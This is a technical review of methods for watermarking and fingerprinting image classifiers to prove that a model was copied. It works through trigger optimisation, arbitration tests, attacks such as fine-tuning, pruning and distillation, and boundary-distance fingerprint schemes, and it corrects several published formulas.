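In the two-weight example, fine-tuning moved the weights to (3, 2) and flipped the label of the opposed trigger, (−0.6, 0.8). Step 3 can now repair that trigger. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss for "plus" at score *s* is $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$. Setting the gradient of the total loss to zero gives

$$P = T + \frac{1-p}{2\lambda_1}\,w$$

where *w* is the pair of fine-tuned weights and *p* is the probability that the fine-tuned classifier gives to "plus" on the adjusted trigger. The trigger moves in the direction of the weights, and it moves further when the classifier is unsure or when λ₁ is small.

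| | Original trigger | Adjusted, λ₁ = 1 | Adjusted, λ₁ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.27, 1.02) | (0.06, 1.24) |
| Score at weights (3, 2) | −0.2 | 1.25 | 2.65 |
| Score at weights (3, 0) | −1.8 | −0.80 | 0.17 |

With λ₁ = 1, the optimised trigger keeps its label until the first weight reaches about 7.7, compared with 2.67 for the original trigger. At a learning rate of 0.05 without weight decay, fine-tuning takes about 44,000 steps to reach that point, compared with 270 for the original.

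The trigger's first coordinate is now less negative, so it opposes the normal data less. Its second coordinate is larger, so more of its score comes from the weight that normal data never affect. The trigger moves 2 units along the axis that normal inputs don't use for every 3 along the axis they do. It therefore ends up further from the line of normal inputs than it started, which is hard to reconcile with Li and Wang's claim that the adjustment makes triggers look normal to the network.

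In the last row, λ₁ = 0.15 is too small to keep the trigger from crossing to the plus side, so an independent classifier with weights near (3, 0) also labels it "plus".

These figures come from one pixel step against one fixed network, and running the full loop gives a different answer. Suppose the clean classifier has weights (2.5, 0) and the owner trains it on the trigger alone, by gradient steps, until the trigger's score reaches 1. For the original trigger, this gives weights of exactly (1, 2). Fine-tuning then returns the first weight to 3 each time, and the owner adjusts the trigger with λ₁ = 1.

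| Round | Trigger at the start | Weights after teaching | Weights after fine-tuning | Trigger's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.60, 0.80) | (1.00, 2.00) | (3, 2.00) | −0.20 |
| 2 | (−0.27, 1.02) | (2.10, 1.52) | (3, 1.52) | 0.76 |
| 3 | (−0.19, 1.01) | (2.24, 1.41) | (3, 1.41) | 0.86 |
| Final state | (−0.16, 1.00) | (2.28, 1.37) | (3, 1.37) | 0.88 |

The first pixel step predicted a score of 1.25, but a network that learns the new trigger and is then fine-tuned gives it only 0.76. The new trigger is easier to learn, so the classifier raises its second weight less while learning it, and the predicted score depended on the larger weight. After a few more rounds, the trigger and the weights stop changing, and the predicted score matches the retrained network's score.

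The final trigger is still decent evidence of copying, since the clean classifier gives it a score of −0.40 and labels it "minus". An ordinary adversarial example against the clean classifier, with the same squared-distance penalty, ends up just past the boundary, at about (0.01, 0.80). It moves only along the first axis because the clean classifier has no second weight. Any other classifier that has no second weight and has learned the normal task well enough also labels that point "plus", without any training on the watermark.

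With λ₁ = 0.15 the loop fails in the same way. By the start of round 3, the trigger is at (0.47, 1.04), where the clean classifier already gives a score of 1.17, so it assigns the trigger's label without any watermark training. The label will last through any amount of normal fine-tuning, but it is not evidence that a model was watermarked.

Values of λ₁ for images aren't comparable with those in the example, because the penalty adds up over thousands of pixel values. Changing every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a squared distance of 7.7. At λ₁ = 0.15 the penalty adds 1.15 to the loss, half the cross-entropy of a ten-class network that gives every class equal probability. Li and Wang compare λ₁ at 0.15, 0.5 and 1, and all three probably constrain the trigger more tightly than the same values do in the example. But their loss doesn't penalise a trigger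 when unmarked networks also give it its label.

*T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, SSW, that uses a similar three-step cycle to make watermarks carry over into extracted models. The owner adjusts the triggers on a simulated stolen network, teaches them to the real one, and then distils the real one into the simulated copy again. Because this tuning can make the triggers match innocent networks, SSW also trains one or more independent networks and requires them to get the triggers wrong.

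Mei and colleagues keep the triggers fixed and adjust the marked network's weights instead. They measure the trigger loss on the simulated copy and differentiate through the copying step to find the weight changes that reduce it. Alternating updates avoid the same calculation for the trigger's pixels. Mei and colleagues got their method to work only after ordinary training. When they started from random weights on CIFAR-10, 30 passes over the data gave 36.5 per cent accuracy and a watermark success rate of 23 per cent, so they train both networks first and add one or two passes of rehearsal at the end. Because the triggers are fixed, they need no independent networks to guard against false matches.

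### Teaching the finished triggers

Once the owner has all the post-triggers, they teach them to the clean network together. Training on triggers alone would wreck its normal behaviour, so Li and Wang add a penalty for any change in its outputs on stand-in images:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{CE}\big(c(u_n), M_{\text{WM}}(P_n)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_{s=1}^{S} \big\|M_{\text{WM}}(G(z_s)) - M_{\text{clean}}(G(z_s))\big\|_1$$

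Here $M_{\text{WM}}$ is the marked network, which starts from the clean network's weights, and $P_n$ is the post-trigger for code *n*. The method uses 50 triggers, ten stand-in images per trigger and λ₂ = 5. The penalty compares all the class scores, not just the winning label, so it also keeps the margins on normal inputs roughly unchanged.

In Li and Wang's paper, this formula has the original trigger $T(u_n)$ in place of the post-trigger. This is surely a slip, since the surrounding text describes injecting post-triggers and the owner later submits post-triggers as evidence. Implementing the formula as printed would train the network on the original triggers, which the loop was supposed to replace. Yan and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the loss for a general list of triggers. Their penalty also squares the differences instead of taking absolute values.

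The penalty probably also helps the labels last. In the two-weight example, keeping the outputs on normal inputs fixed keeps the first weight at 2.5, so the classifier can learn a trigger only through its second weight, and fine-tuning has less to undo. With the penalty, even the original trigger (−0.6, 0.8) keeps its label until the first weight reaches about 4.2, compared with 2.67 without it. The loop's final trigger keeps its label up to about 8.7.

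An experiment by Yan and colleagues fits this. They marked networks with 100 generated images as triggers, using the stand-in penalty but not optimising the triggers. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on 20 per cent of the training data, every network still gave every trigger its secret label. A post-trigger that survives fine-tuning therefore doesn't show by itself that the pixel adjustment was responsible. Showing that requires comparing it with an unadjusted trigger that the owner injected in the same way, as Li and Wang do in their persistence tests.

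### The arbiter's check

With plain triggers, the arbiter can verify a claim exactly. For each code, they recompute the image and label, check the link to the next two codes where available, and test whether the suspect service returns that label. Renaming the classes doesn't help a copyist, because the arbiter can recover the renaming by comparing triggers that get the same answer.

Post-triggers break the first part of this check, because they are no longer exactly what the encoder produces. Li and Wang replace it with a fuzzy one. The arbiter accepts the image $e$ for code *u* if

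$$\|T(u) - e\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

They set the threshold ε to the largest distance they found between a trigger and its post-trigger. To test whether different triggers could be confused, they produced 30 triggers, the 30 matching post-triggers and 30 independent triggers for each encoder. They found no mix-ups, even at five times the threshold.

The formula adds up absolute differences, but ε is based on Euclidean distances. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the sum of absolute differences can be up to 55 times the Euclidean distance, reaching that ratio when the change is spread evenly over the pixels. An arbiter who applies a Euclidean ε to the sum of absolute differences could reject nearly every genuine post-trigger, so the formula and ε need to use the same measure.

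The test for mix-ups also covers only honest triggers. A false claimant could pick a key, build a chain of codes, and then adjust each image until an innocent network returns the required label. The fuzzy check will accept these images if the adjustments are within ε, which must be large enough to allow the real owner's optimised changes. A larger λ₁ keeps post-triggers closer to the originals and allows a smaller ε, which limits how much a forger can adjust the images. Owners therefore have a good reason not to choose the smallest λ₁ that gives lasting labels.

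Liu and colleagues show that this kind of forgery works against similar schemes. One of them, DAWN, derives its secret labels from a keyed hash that is meant to ignore small changes to an image. When Liu and colleagues made adversarial examples by changing each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, the hash treated more than 88 per cent of them as unchanged, and a cheat can discard the rest. Registering the claim in advance doesn't fully solve this, because adversarial examples made for one network often work on others. On CIFAR-10, the accused network gave the chosen wrong label to 69.3 per cent of the images they had prepared without access to it, although it had a different architecture and different training data.

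They trace the problem to accusers who depart from the prescribed way of making triggers, and they think it more effective for the arbiter to train several independent networks and reject any claim that also succeeds against those. That would suit post-triggers well, because it would catch both forged triggers and honest ones that the loop has pushed too far towards their labels.

An owner who gives up optimisation can go back to exact checks. In the scheme of Choi and colleagues, the arbiter can recompute every trigger image from a secret seed by repeatedly applying a one-way function. *Solving the Capsulation Attack against Backdoor-based Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2022) derives labels from images instead. The owner picks ordinary training images, hashes each one into a code, and derives its label from that code and the codes before it in the chain. There is no encoder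 output to compare with, so the check doesn't need to allow approximate matches. However, the owner can't then tune an image towards a fixed label, because changing a single pixel changes the hash and usually the label.

Li and Wang's rule for passing the whole test has a second slip. If the suspect service matches a share $\hat\mu$ of *K* triggers, the algorithm computes the standard error $\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)/K}$ and then passes the claim if

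$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{C} - \hat\mu\right) \le \tau$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is the tolerated rate of false accusations. The standard error never appears in the condition. Since $\hat\mu$ is at most 1, the quantity in brackets is never below −1, and Φ never falls below about 0.16. With ten classes, a perfect match on every trigger gives 0.18. At a usual tolerance of 0.05 the rule as printed rejects everybody, including the rightful owner with an undamaged watermark.

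Li and Wang clearly meant to divide by $\hat\sigma$ first. For 15 matches out of 50 with ten classes, this gives −0.2/0.065, or about −3.1, and a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The exact binomial probability is 7 in 100,000, so the corrected rule is too cautious by more than a factor of ten. It also fails when every trigger matches, because the standard error is then zero. Using the standard error for an innocent network, $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/50}$, gives about 1 in a million, which is too low. An arbiter should use the binomial sum, which is exact, works when every trigger matches and takes no longer to compute.

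## What the tests of optimised triggers found

Li and Wang tested post-triggers on four standard image collections. They used LeNet, a small early network, for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech101, which has photographs of objects in 101 classes. They tested four trigger encoders on each collection, for a total of 16 settings. In each setting they marked a network with 50 triggers, either plain ones straight from the encoder or post-triggers from the full 30-round loop. They ran the accuracy and fine-tuning experiments twenty times.

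### Accuracy on normal images

The network learned the triggers alone, with 500 stand-in images, or with 500 real training photographs. Li and Wang measured its accuracy on test images once it gave 90 per cent of the triggers their secret labels. Teaching it the triggers alone ruined its accuracy every time. Stand-in images did the least damage, even less than real photographs, and Li and Wang conclude that an owner who has the training data should still use stand-ins.

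That conclusion is too strong, because the two methods differ in their loss as well as their images. The loss used with stand-ins kept all of the network's class scores close to those of the clean network, while the loss used with photographs was ordinary cross-entropy on the labels. The difference in results could come entirely from the loss, and a run that combined real photographs with the score penalty would have shown whether it does.

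Post-triggers generally reduce accuracy less than plain triggers do. Li and Wang explain that the optimiser has already tuned them towards their labels, so the network has less to learn, and add that faster marking can make up for the time spent on optimisation. Likewise, the adjusted trigger in the two-weight example needs a smaller change of weights. But a trigger is also easy to learn if the clean network already comes close to giving its label, and then independent networks may give that label too. None of the experiments measured how often unmarked networks match post-triggers, so nobody knows how many extra false matches come with these savings.

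They also raised the number of post-triggers from 50 to 1,000 in steps of 50. The network learned them about equally well throughout, but the loss of accuracy on normal images limited how many could be used. That loss was greatest on MNIST and Caltech101. A thousand odd labels should have a larger effect in these two cases, because LeNet, the MNIST network, is tiny and Caltech101 has only about 9,000 pictures.

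### Fine-tuning

Li and Wang taught models plain triggers and post-triggers in the same way for the fine-tuning test, using stand-in images, so any difference comes from the triggers. Post-triggers lost fewer labels than plain triggers in every setting. Triggers from the stand-in generator lasted best across the four collections.

The direction of the effect is fairly certain, because it was the same in all 16 settings, but its size is less certain. The results are reported only as plots, without the learning rate or the number of passes. Because so much depends on the learning rate, the plots could mean either that the watermark is robust or that the test was mild.

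Li and Wang consider the watermark safe from fine-tuning, even by a copyist who has the whole training set, because recall stayed above chance in every test. But an owner needs more than that to prove ownership. With ten classes, 20 per cent recall is twice the chance rate, but it gives only 10 of the 15 matches the owner needs. With 100 classes the owner needs far fewer matches, so above-chance recall on CIFAR-100 is much closer to a working watermark than it is on CIFAR-10.

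They also say that resistance to fine-tuning on stand-in images is only "partially transferred" to fine-tuning on real ones. This is to be expected, since the simulation in the optimisation loop is mild. They report results only for fine-tuning on photographs, so the amount of resistance lost is unknown. Measuring it would require fine-tuning the same marked network once on stand-ins and once on photographs.

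### Adversarial tuning, and the retrained copy as a filter

The fine-tuning test assumes the copyist knows nothing about the triggers. In the adversarial tuning test, the copyist runs the public encoder on random codes, gives all the resulting images one label, say class 70, and trains the copied network on them. The network learns to assign class 70 to any image the encoder produces, including the owner's triggers.

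This reduced the recall of many of the plain triggers to around chance. Wonder Filter did worst, since its out-of-range pixels are very easy to learn. Using the stand-in generator as the encoder and optimising the triggers both helped.

However, the copyist in this test forges only plain triggers, even though the owner uses optimised ones. Li and Wang hold that security should not depend on keeping the scheme secret. By that standard, the copyist can also run the optimiser on the copied network with their own keys, then tune on the forged post-triggers. The counterargument, that post-triggers follow a distribution too complicated for an adversary to handle, may be true, but no experiment has tested it.

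Adversarial tuning also makes the network worse on normal images, which should deter copyists. Li and Wang point out that a copyist can avoid this loss by keeping two networks. The unaltered stolen network answers customers, and the retrained copy only checks incoming images. The service refuses any image that the copy puts in class 70, so the stolen network never answers the owner's triggers.

The copyist loses the ordinary pictures that really belong to class 70. If all *C* classes are equally common, these make up 1/*C* of queries, which is 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent on CIFAR-100. The service also has to run two networks instead of one.

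Li and Wang treat 1/*C* as the largest share of ordinary queries that the filter can spoil, which is true only if the retrained copy never puts other pictures in class 70. If it does so for 2 per cent of them, a service with 100 classes refuses about 3 per cent of its queries. But the copyist can also do better than 1/*C* by having the service answer "class 70" instead of refusing a suspicious picture. Customers who sent a real class-70 picture then get the right answer, and the owner's triggers match their secret labels only one time in *C*, as they would by chance. The filter spoils only the answers for the 2 per cent of pictures that the copy misplaces. With many classes and a good retrained copy, it has almost no effect on ordinary customers.

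The demonstration of the filter uses plain Wonder Filter triggers on CIFAR-100, the easiest possible target. Over up to 30 passes of adversarial tuning, the copy learned to recognise triggers it had not trained on. There is no such demonstration for post-triggers, but the recall results give some evidence about them, because a post-trigger that keeps its secret label in the retrained copy gets past the filter.

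### Pruning

Pruning removes neurons from a network, usually the ones that contribute least. Li and Wang pruned watermarked networks until recall of the triggers fell below chance, then recorded how much normal accuracy the networks had lost.

| Normal accuracy lost before the mark failed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain triggers | 12.3% | 24.7% | 11.8% | 22.5% |
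| Post-triggers | 25.7% | 40.9% | 25.5% | 41.3% |

These are the only exact figures for persistence in the work, and post-triggers do better by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2. The optimiser never simulates pruning, so the advantage extends to an attack that the triggers were not optimised to withstand.

In practice, the owner gains little. A copyist would not give up 12 per cent of a digit reader's accuracy to remove the triggers, so plain triggers already last longer than the network stays useful. The table also puts the point of failure too late, because an owner with ten classes and 50 triggers loses the case once recall drops below 30 per cent, well before it reaches chance. The copyist can get there with less pruning and less damage to the network. All of these networks also learned their triggers alongside real training photographs, which the owner in this scenario doesn't have.

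The optimiser may also have produced this result by changing some triggers so that their labels fit the normal task. Those triggers would do well in a pruning test without being evidence of copying. Giving the same post-triggers to an unmarked network would show whether this is happening.

Pruning alone is also a weak attack, because the copyist can repair the damage by fine-tuning. In *Reliable Model Watermarking*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) alternated pruning and fine-tuning, using a fifth of the training set, and stopped when accuracy had dropped by more than 5 per cent or the pruning rate had passed 75 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the established margin-based watermarking scheme kept 10.4 per cent of its trigger labels after the attack, while accuracy on normal images rose from 85.7 to 87.2 per cent. Post-triggers have not been tested against the combined attack.

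### Telling one key's triggers from another's

The arbiter's fuzzy check passed the test for mix-ups between codes even at five times the threshold ε (the largest distance between a trigger and its own post-trigger). Li and Wang also plotted 10 and 15 times ε but made no claim about those results.

Some arithmetic suggests why. An unchanged trigger has no distance penalty, so at the minimum of the loss the penalty can't exceed the unchanged trigger's cross-entropy. That cross-entropy is 2.3 if the fine-tuned network gives ten classes equal probability. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the post-trigger then lies at most 1.5 from its original for λ₁ = 1 and at most 3.9 for λ₁ = 0.15. Two independent 32 × 32 colour images of uniform noise are about 22.6 apart. Five times the larger bound is 19.6, which is still small enough to separate them, but ten times is 39, which is too large.

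So the test supports the claim that honest keys won't collide by accident, at least for noise.

### Missing experiments and later work

None of these experiments tested whether a person or a detector could tell post-triggers from normal images. Li and Wang measured how much each post-trigger differs from its own plain trigger, and for three of the four encoders the plain trigger is not meant to resemble a photograph.

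They also didn't test extraction, in which the copyist trains a new network on the old one's outputs. They argue that publishing the stand-in generator would not help a copyist do this, because by the end of distillation the generator makes only hard images, and a new network can't learn well from those alone. But a copyist who has the stolen weights can run the distillation again from the start. Fang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and lost about two points of accuracy. Extraction is often the harder test for a watermark. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a scheme based on random smoothing kept 75.8 per cent of its trigger labels after pruning and fine-tuning, but only 2.4 per cent after extraction.

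Nobody appears to have repeated the post-trigger experiments, and doing so would take some work. Li and Wang write that their code is available, but the footnote that should give the address contains only "some github lib".

The closest thing to outside support is an earlier method, *Robust Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Bi-Level Optimization* (2021), which also adjusts the triggers and the network in turn. It was tested against fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting on a range of datasets and networks. This makes it more plausible that optimising triggers is worthwhile, but it isn't a replication because the method also hardens the weights and optimises the triggers differently.

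Four months after the post-trigger paper, the original researchers, Li and colleagues, trained small classifiers to detect trigger queries. They tested the classifiers on four kinds of trigger, including noise and Wonder Filter, two of the encoders from the earlier work, but not on post-triggers. As a remedy, they proposed using ordinary training photographs as triggers, which does not help an owner who has no such photographs.

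*Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares six watermarking schemes but again leaves out post-triggers. The 2022 experiments needed its design, which tracks how much of the mark is left at each level of lost accuracy instead of reporting one point of failure. The copyist has a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set and tries fine-tuning, pruning, and adversarial overwriting, which means teaching the network new labels for the owner's actual triggers. Overwriting did the most damage to the mark for the least loss of accuracy. An attacker who has seen the owner's triggers in court could do this, but the 2022 tests go no further than forgeries.

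Zhu and colleagues, whose group again includes Li and Wang, did test their triggers against an anomaly detector. They also corrected for false matches, with a method that would also work for post-triggers. Their triggers are realistic pictures from an image generator that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong, and the owner teaches the network the right answers. A better independent classifier might also get them right, so the owner keeps back an equal number of similar pictures that the marked network still gets wrong, and subtracts the score on these from the score on the triggers. After this subtraction, unmarked networks scored −1, 0.2 and 0 per cent on the three datasets. An owner of post-triggers could optimise 100, teach the network 50 of them, and keep the other 50 as the comparison. If a suspect network matches both halves equally often, the matches come from the optimisation and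 the network is probably not a copy.

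## How far from the decision boundary a trigger should lie

Li and Wang's loop controls a trigger's distance from the decision boundary only indirectly, through its loss, while other methods set that distance directly. The trigger should lie far enough past the boundary that a small change to the network doesn't flip its label, but not so far that networks other people trained will probably give it the same label.

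Most of these methods don't train the network. Sun and colleagues use "watermark" for marks that require modifying the network and "fingerprint" for properties that the owner extracts from a finished network without changing it. In the methods here, a fingerprint is a set of images with the labels that the owner's network already gives them. The owner checks a suspect service in the same way as with triggers.

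### Bending the boundary around chosen inputs

The first method to use inputs near the boundary was a watermark, described in *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking* (Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, 2017). It alters pictures of handwritten digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the network's error. Some digits cross the boundary and get a wrong label, while others stay on the correct side but move closer to it. The owner takes equal numbers of both and fine-tunes the network until it labels all of them correctly. Training on the digits that had crossed bends the boundary, and training on the others keeps it from bending much elsewhere.

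The secret labels are therefore the correct ones, and a network is suspected of being a copy if it recognises digits that other networks get wrong. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an independent network has a 50 per cent chance of getting each one right. With 100 inputs, they accept a claim if fewer than 42 answers are wrong, which keeps the risk of a false accusation just under 5 per cent. Their assumption holds only if the disturbance is strong. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, some unmarked networks passed the test when the disturbance was 0.025 or 0.1, and none did at 0.5.

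The mark survived fairly well when Le Merrer and colleagues fine-tuned three marked networks on 1,000 new adversarial digits. The networks lost 18, 28 and 37 of their 100 labels on average, nearly always few enough to pass a test with a 5 per cent risk of a false match. That risk is far too high for an accusation of theft. A limit of 1 in 10,000 allows only 31 wrong answers, so the third network would usually escape detection. That network also lost 60 labels when they pruned half its weights, while its accuracy stayed at 98.7 per cent.

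### The margin makes the label last

Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, dropped the training step and searched for suitable inputs to a network that was already finished. The search starts from a picture that the network puts in class *i*, picks another class *j*, and changes the pixels to minimise

$$\max\big(0,\ z_i(x) - z_j(x) + k\big) + \max\big(0,\ \max_{t \ne i,j} z_t(x) - z_i(x)\big)$$

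where the *z* are the class scores. The sum reaches zero when class *j* leads class *i* by at least *k* and class *i* is ahead of all the others. The constant *k* is therefore the smallest margin the owner will accept.

The owner can't control how far a copyist's fine-tuning shifts the scores, but can choose triggers with a larger margin, which keep their labels under larger shifts. The drawback is that an input with a large margin usually lies well inside the region of class *j*, where other networks tend to assign the same label.

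Cao and colleagues compared methods that place inputs at different distances from the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, they tested 100 inputs per method on 15 altered copies of the owner's network and 80 independent models.

| Method | Where the inputs end up | Lowest match among copies | Highest match among independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one large step | Often far past the boundary | 74% | 78% |
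| Same method in tiny steps, stopping at the first label change | Barely past it | 9% | 3% |
| IPGuard | Past it by a chosen margin | 71% | 9% |

A single large step produces labels that last, but independent models share them. Tiny steps produce labels that independent models don't share, but those labels are easily lost, and a copy with some of its filters pruned matched only 9 per cent of them. IPGuard leaves a wide gap between copies and independent models, and every copy that Cao and colleagues made by fine-tuning or retraining matched all 100 labels.

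The independent models match less often than the 10 per cent expected from random guessing, because most of them still recognise the object in the starting picture. The low rate helps the owner, but it depends on *k* and on the pictures, so the owner has to measure it.

These results probably make IPGuard look better than it is. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on the owner's training data and chose *k* separately for each dataset using the same suspect networks they reported results on. IPGuard did much worse in later tests by other researchers.

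### Two limits on the distance

*Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024) divides every fingerprinting scheme into the choice of queries, the summary of the answers and the rule for deciding, and observes that few schemes rest on a mathematical formulation. For the choice of queries, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) supply one in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*. Their method, AnaFP, has four steps:

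1. Choose training pictures that the owner's network classifies correctly with a large margin (at least 8 on CIFAR-10). Independent models are likely to recognise these too.
2. For each picture *x*, find the smallest disturbance δ that changes the network's label. The point *x* + δ is on the boundary.
3. Choose a stretch factor τ greater than 1.
4. Use *x* + τδ as the fingerprint input, with the label that the owner's network gives it.

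A stretch factor of 2 puts the input as far beyond the boundary as the starting picture was in front of it. Yang and colleagues derive a lower limit on τ, which protects the label from changes to the network, and an upper limit, which keeps independent models from giving the same label:

$$1 + \frac{2\epsilon}{c\,\|\delta\|} \;<\; \tau \;<\; \frac{m}{2L\,\|\delta\|}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

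- ‖δ‖ is the length of the disturbance, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.
- *c* is the steepness of the owner's network at the boundary, meaning how much the gap between the two tied scores opens per unit of distance.
- ε is the most that a copyist's changes to the network can move any one class score at the fingerprint input.
- *m* is the smallest margin by which independent models hold the correct label on the starting picture.
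- *L* is the most that the scores of an independent model can change per unit of distance between the starting picture and the fingerprint input. It applies to the length of the whole vector of score changes.

The fingerprint input lies (τ − 1)‖δ‖ past the boundary, so its margin is about *c*(τ − 1)‖δ‖. In the worst case, the copyist's training lowers the winning score by ε and raises the rival's by ε, so the margin must be more than 2ε, which sets the lower limit.

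The upper limit depends on the independent models' margin on the original picture, which is at least *m*. Moving a distance τ‖δ‖ changes each of their scores by at most *L*τ‖δ‖, so the gap between two scores changes by at most 2*L*τ‖δ‖. The models still give the original label as long as 2*L*τ‖δ‖ is less than *m*.

Suppose ‖δ‖ = 0.5, *c* = 8, ε = 1, *m* = 6 and *L* = 2. The limits are then 1 + 2/4 = 1.5 and 6/2 = 3.

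| Stretch factor τ | Owner's margin | Margin left after the worst fine-tuning | Independent models' remaining margin for the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | −1 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2.25 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 10 | 8 | −1 |

A negative number means that the label may change. If the copyist trains harder and ε rises to 4, the lower limit also becomes 3 and the interval is empty. No distance from this picture then gives both guarantees, so the owner has to discard the picture.

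Multiplying the limits by ‖δ‖ shows which pictures are useful. A valid input exists only if

$$\|\delta\| + \frac{2\epsilon}{c} < \frac{m}{2L}$$

The owner wants an image that independent models classify confidently but that lies close to a steep part of the decision boundary of the owner's network. Such images are rare because networks trained on the same data tend to be confident about the same images. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues got no valid inputs when they started from images with a margin below 2.5, three from margins between 2.5 and 5, and 57 from larger margins.

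The upper limit is stricter than it needs to be. *L* bounds the length of the whole vector of score changes, so the gap between two scores can change by at most √2*L*τ‖δ‖, not the 2*L*τ‖δ‖ that the limit assumes. Using the smaller bound raises the limit by 41 per cent, from 3 to about 4.2 in the example, so the interval is no longer empty when ε is 4. The condition also requires independent models to keep the original label, although the owner only needs them not to give the fingerprint's label.

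A trigger that meets the lower limit could still lose its new label to a third class with a score close behind, because the derivation considers only the gap between the new label's score and the original label's. The derivation also assumes that this gap grows linearly past the boundary.

### From a guarantee to a filter

The limits are guarantees only if ε, *m* and *L* cover every possible copy and every possible independent model, which nobody can measure. Yang and colleagues estimate these three values from six copies that they altered by fine-tuning or distillation and six independent networks. Because ε depends on where the input is, and so on τ, they try 500 values of τ between 1 and the upper limit and keep the one furthest from both limits.

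On CIFAR-10, no picture gave a valid input when *m* was the value that 90 or 80 per cent of the independent models exceed and *L* was correspondingly strict. Using the medians for both gave 56 valid inputs. Much looser thresholds gave 1,158, but detection of copies was worse. The published CIFAR-10 results use the medians, so roughly half of the six independent models fall short of the assumed margin on any given picture. With these thresholds, the inequality is a sensible way to filter inputs but does not prove that they work.

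The filter is effective, though. Yang and colleagues tested it on 120 new independent models and on 20 altered copies from each of several attacks. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy matches more of the fingerprint than a randomly chosen independent model. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Change to the copied network | IPGuard, CIFAR-10 | AnaFP, CIFAR-10 | AnaFP, CIFAR-100 |
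|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.963 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.741 | 0.979 | 0.954 |
| Training on adversarial examples as well | 0.616 | 0.983 | 0.930 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.989 | 0.956 |
| Distillation into a new network | 0.559 | 0.756 | 0.596 |
| Pruning, then distillation | 0.596 | 0.689 | 0.574 |

The fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 ran for 200 passes from a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the original training rate. This is a reasonable test, but milder than fine-tuning at 0.05, which Chen and colleagues used to remove watermarks. Distillation is much more damaging. At the decision threshold that Yang and colleagues report for the fingerprint on CIFAR-10, it identified 80 per cent of distilled copies but also misclassified 22 per cent of independent models as copies.

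Even the high AUCs don't show that an owner could make accusations safely. A test on 120 independent models can't measure a false-accusation rate much below 1 per cent, while papers in this literature aim for 1 in 10,000 or less when they set watermark thresholds.

The choice of distance seems to account for part of the gain. Yang and colleagues also tried stretching every input to the same difference between its top two probabilities, but this separated copies from independent models less well than fitting τ to each picture. A much simpler method, from *Queries, Representation & Detection*, uses pictures that the owner's network misclassifies. In the same CIFAR-10 tests it scored 0.723 overall, against 0.715 for IPGuard and 0.957 for AnaFP, and took 20 seconds to prepare instead of 33 minutes. Placing an input carefully therefore helps little if the owner ignores how other networks respond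 to it.

### Where many boundaries meet

AnaFP handles one boundary at a time. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places each input near the point where all the class regions meet. It adjusts the image until the network gives one chosen class a probability somewhat above 1/*C* and divides the rest equally among the other *C* − 1 classes.

They argue that this gives a larger margin for the same confidence. Take a network with ten classes that gives the winning class a probability of 0.55. If a single rival has the remaining 0.45, the gap between their scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If nine rivals have 0.05 each, the gap is ln(0.55/0.05), or about 2.4. However, nine classes could then overtake the winner instead of one, and IPGuard can also reach a margin of 2.4 by choosing a larger *k*.

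The experiments suggest that placement contributes little by itself. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, these inputs had an AUC of 0.691, hardly better than IPGuard's 0.675 in the same study. The full method reached 0.893 by adding three things:

- Each input becomes a group of five, in which the others are slightly altered versions with different labels. An independent model has to reproduce the whole pattern to match completely.
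- The owner tests every group on nine altered copies and nine independent models, and keeps the 40 groups that separate them best.
- Each group gets its own match threshold, nearer to the average of whichever set of models behaves more consistently. For example, if copies match 80 per cent of a group with a standard deviation of 10 points, and independent models match 20 per cent with a deviation of 5, the threshold is 40 per cent.

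The last step alone raised the AUC from 0.812 to 0.893. On CIFAR-100 the full method scored 0.953 after fine-tuning and 0.927 after distillation. The distillation score is far above AnaFP's 0.596, but the two were measured on different sets of networks, and Geng and colleagues did not include AnaFP in their comparison. They also made their reference copies by fine-tuning, distillation and adversarial training, three of the six attacks in the test, so an owner who has not anticipated how a copy will be made should expect somewhat lower scores.

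### Sampling altered copies

A simpler approach is to generate many candidate images, alter the network in many ways and keep only the images whose labels never change. Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues (2024) do this in *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks*. They blend two photographs from different classes and consider the blend only if the network puts it in a third class. They then make 64 copies of the network, add random noise to the weights of each, and keep the blend only if all 64 give it the same label as the original network. Despite the paper's title, the method is a fingerprint in the sense used here, because the network is never trained on these images.

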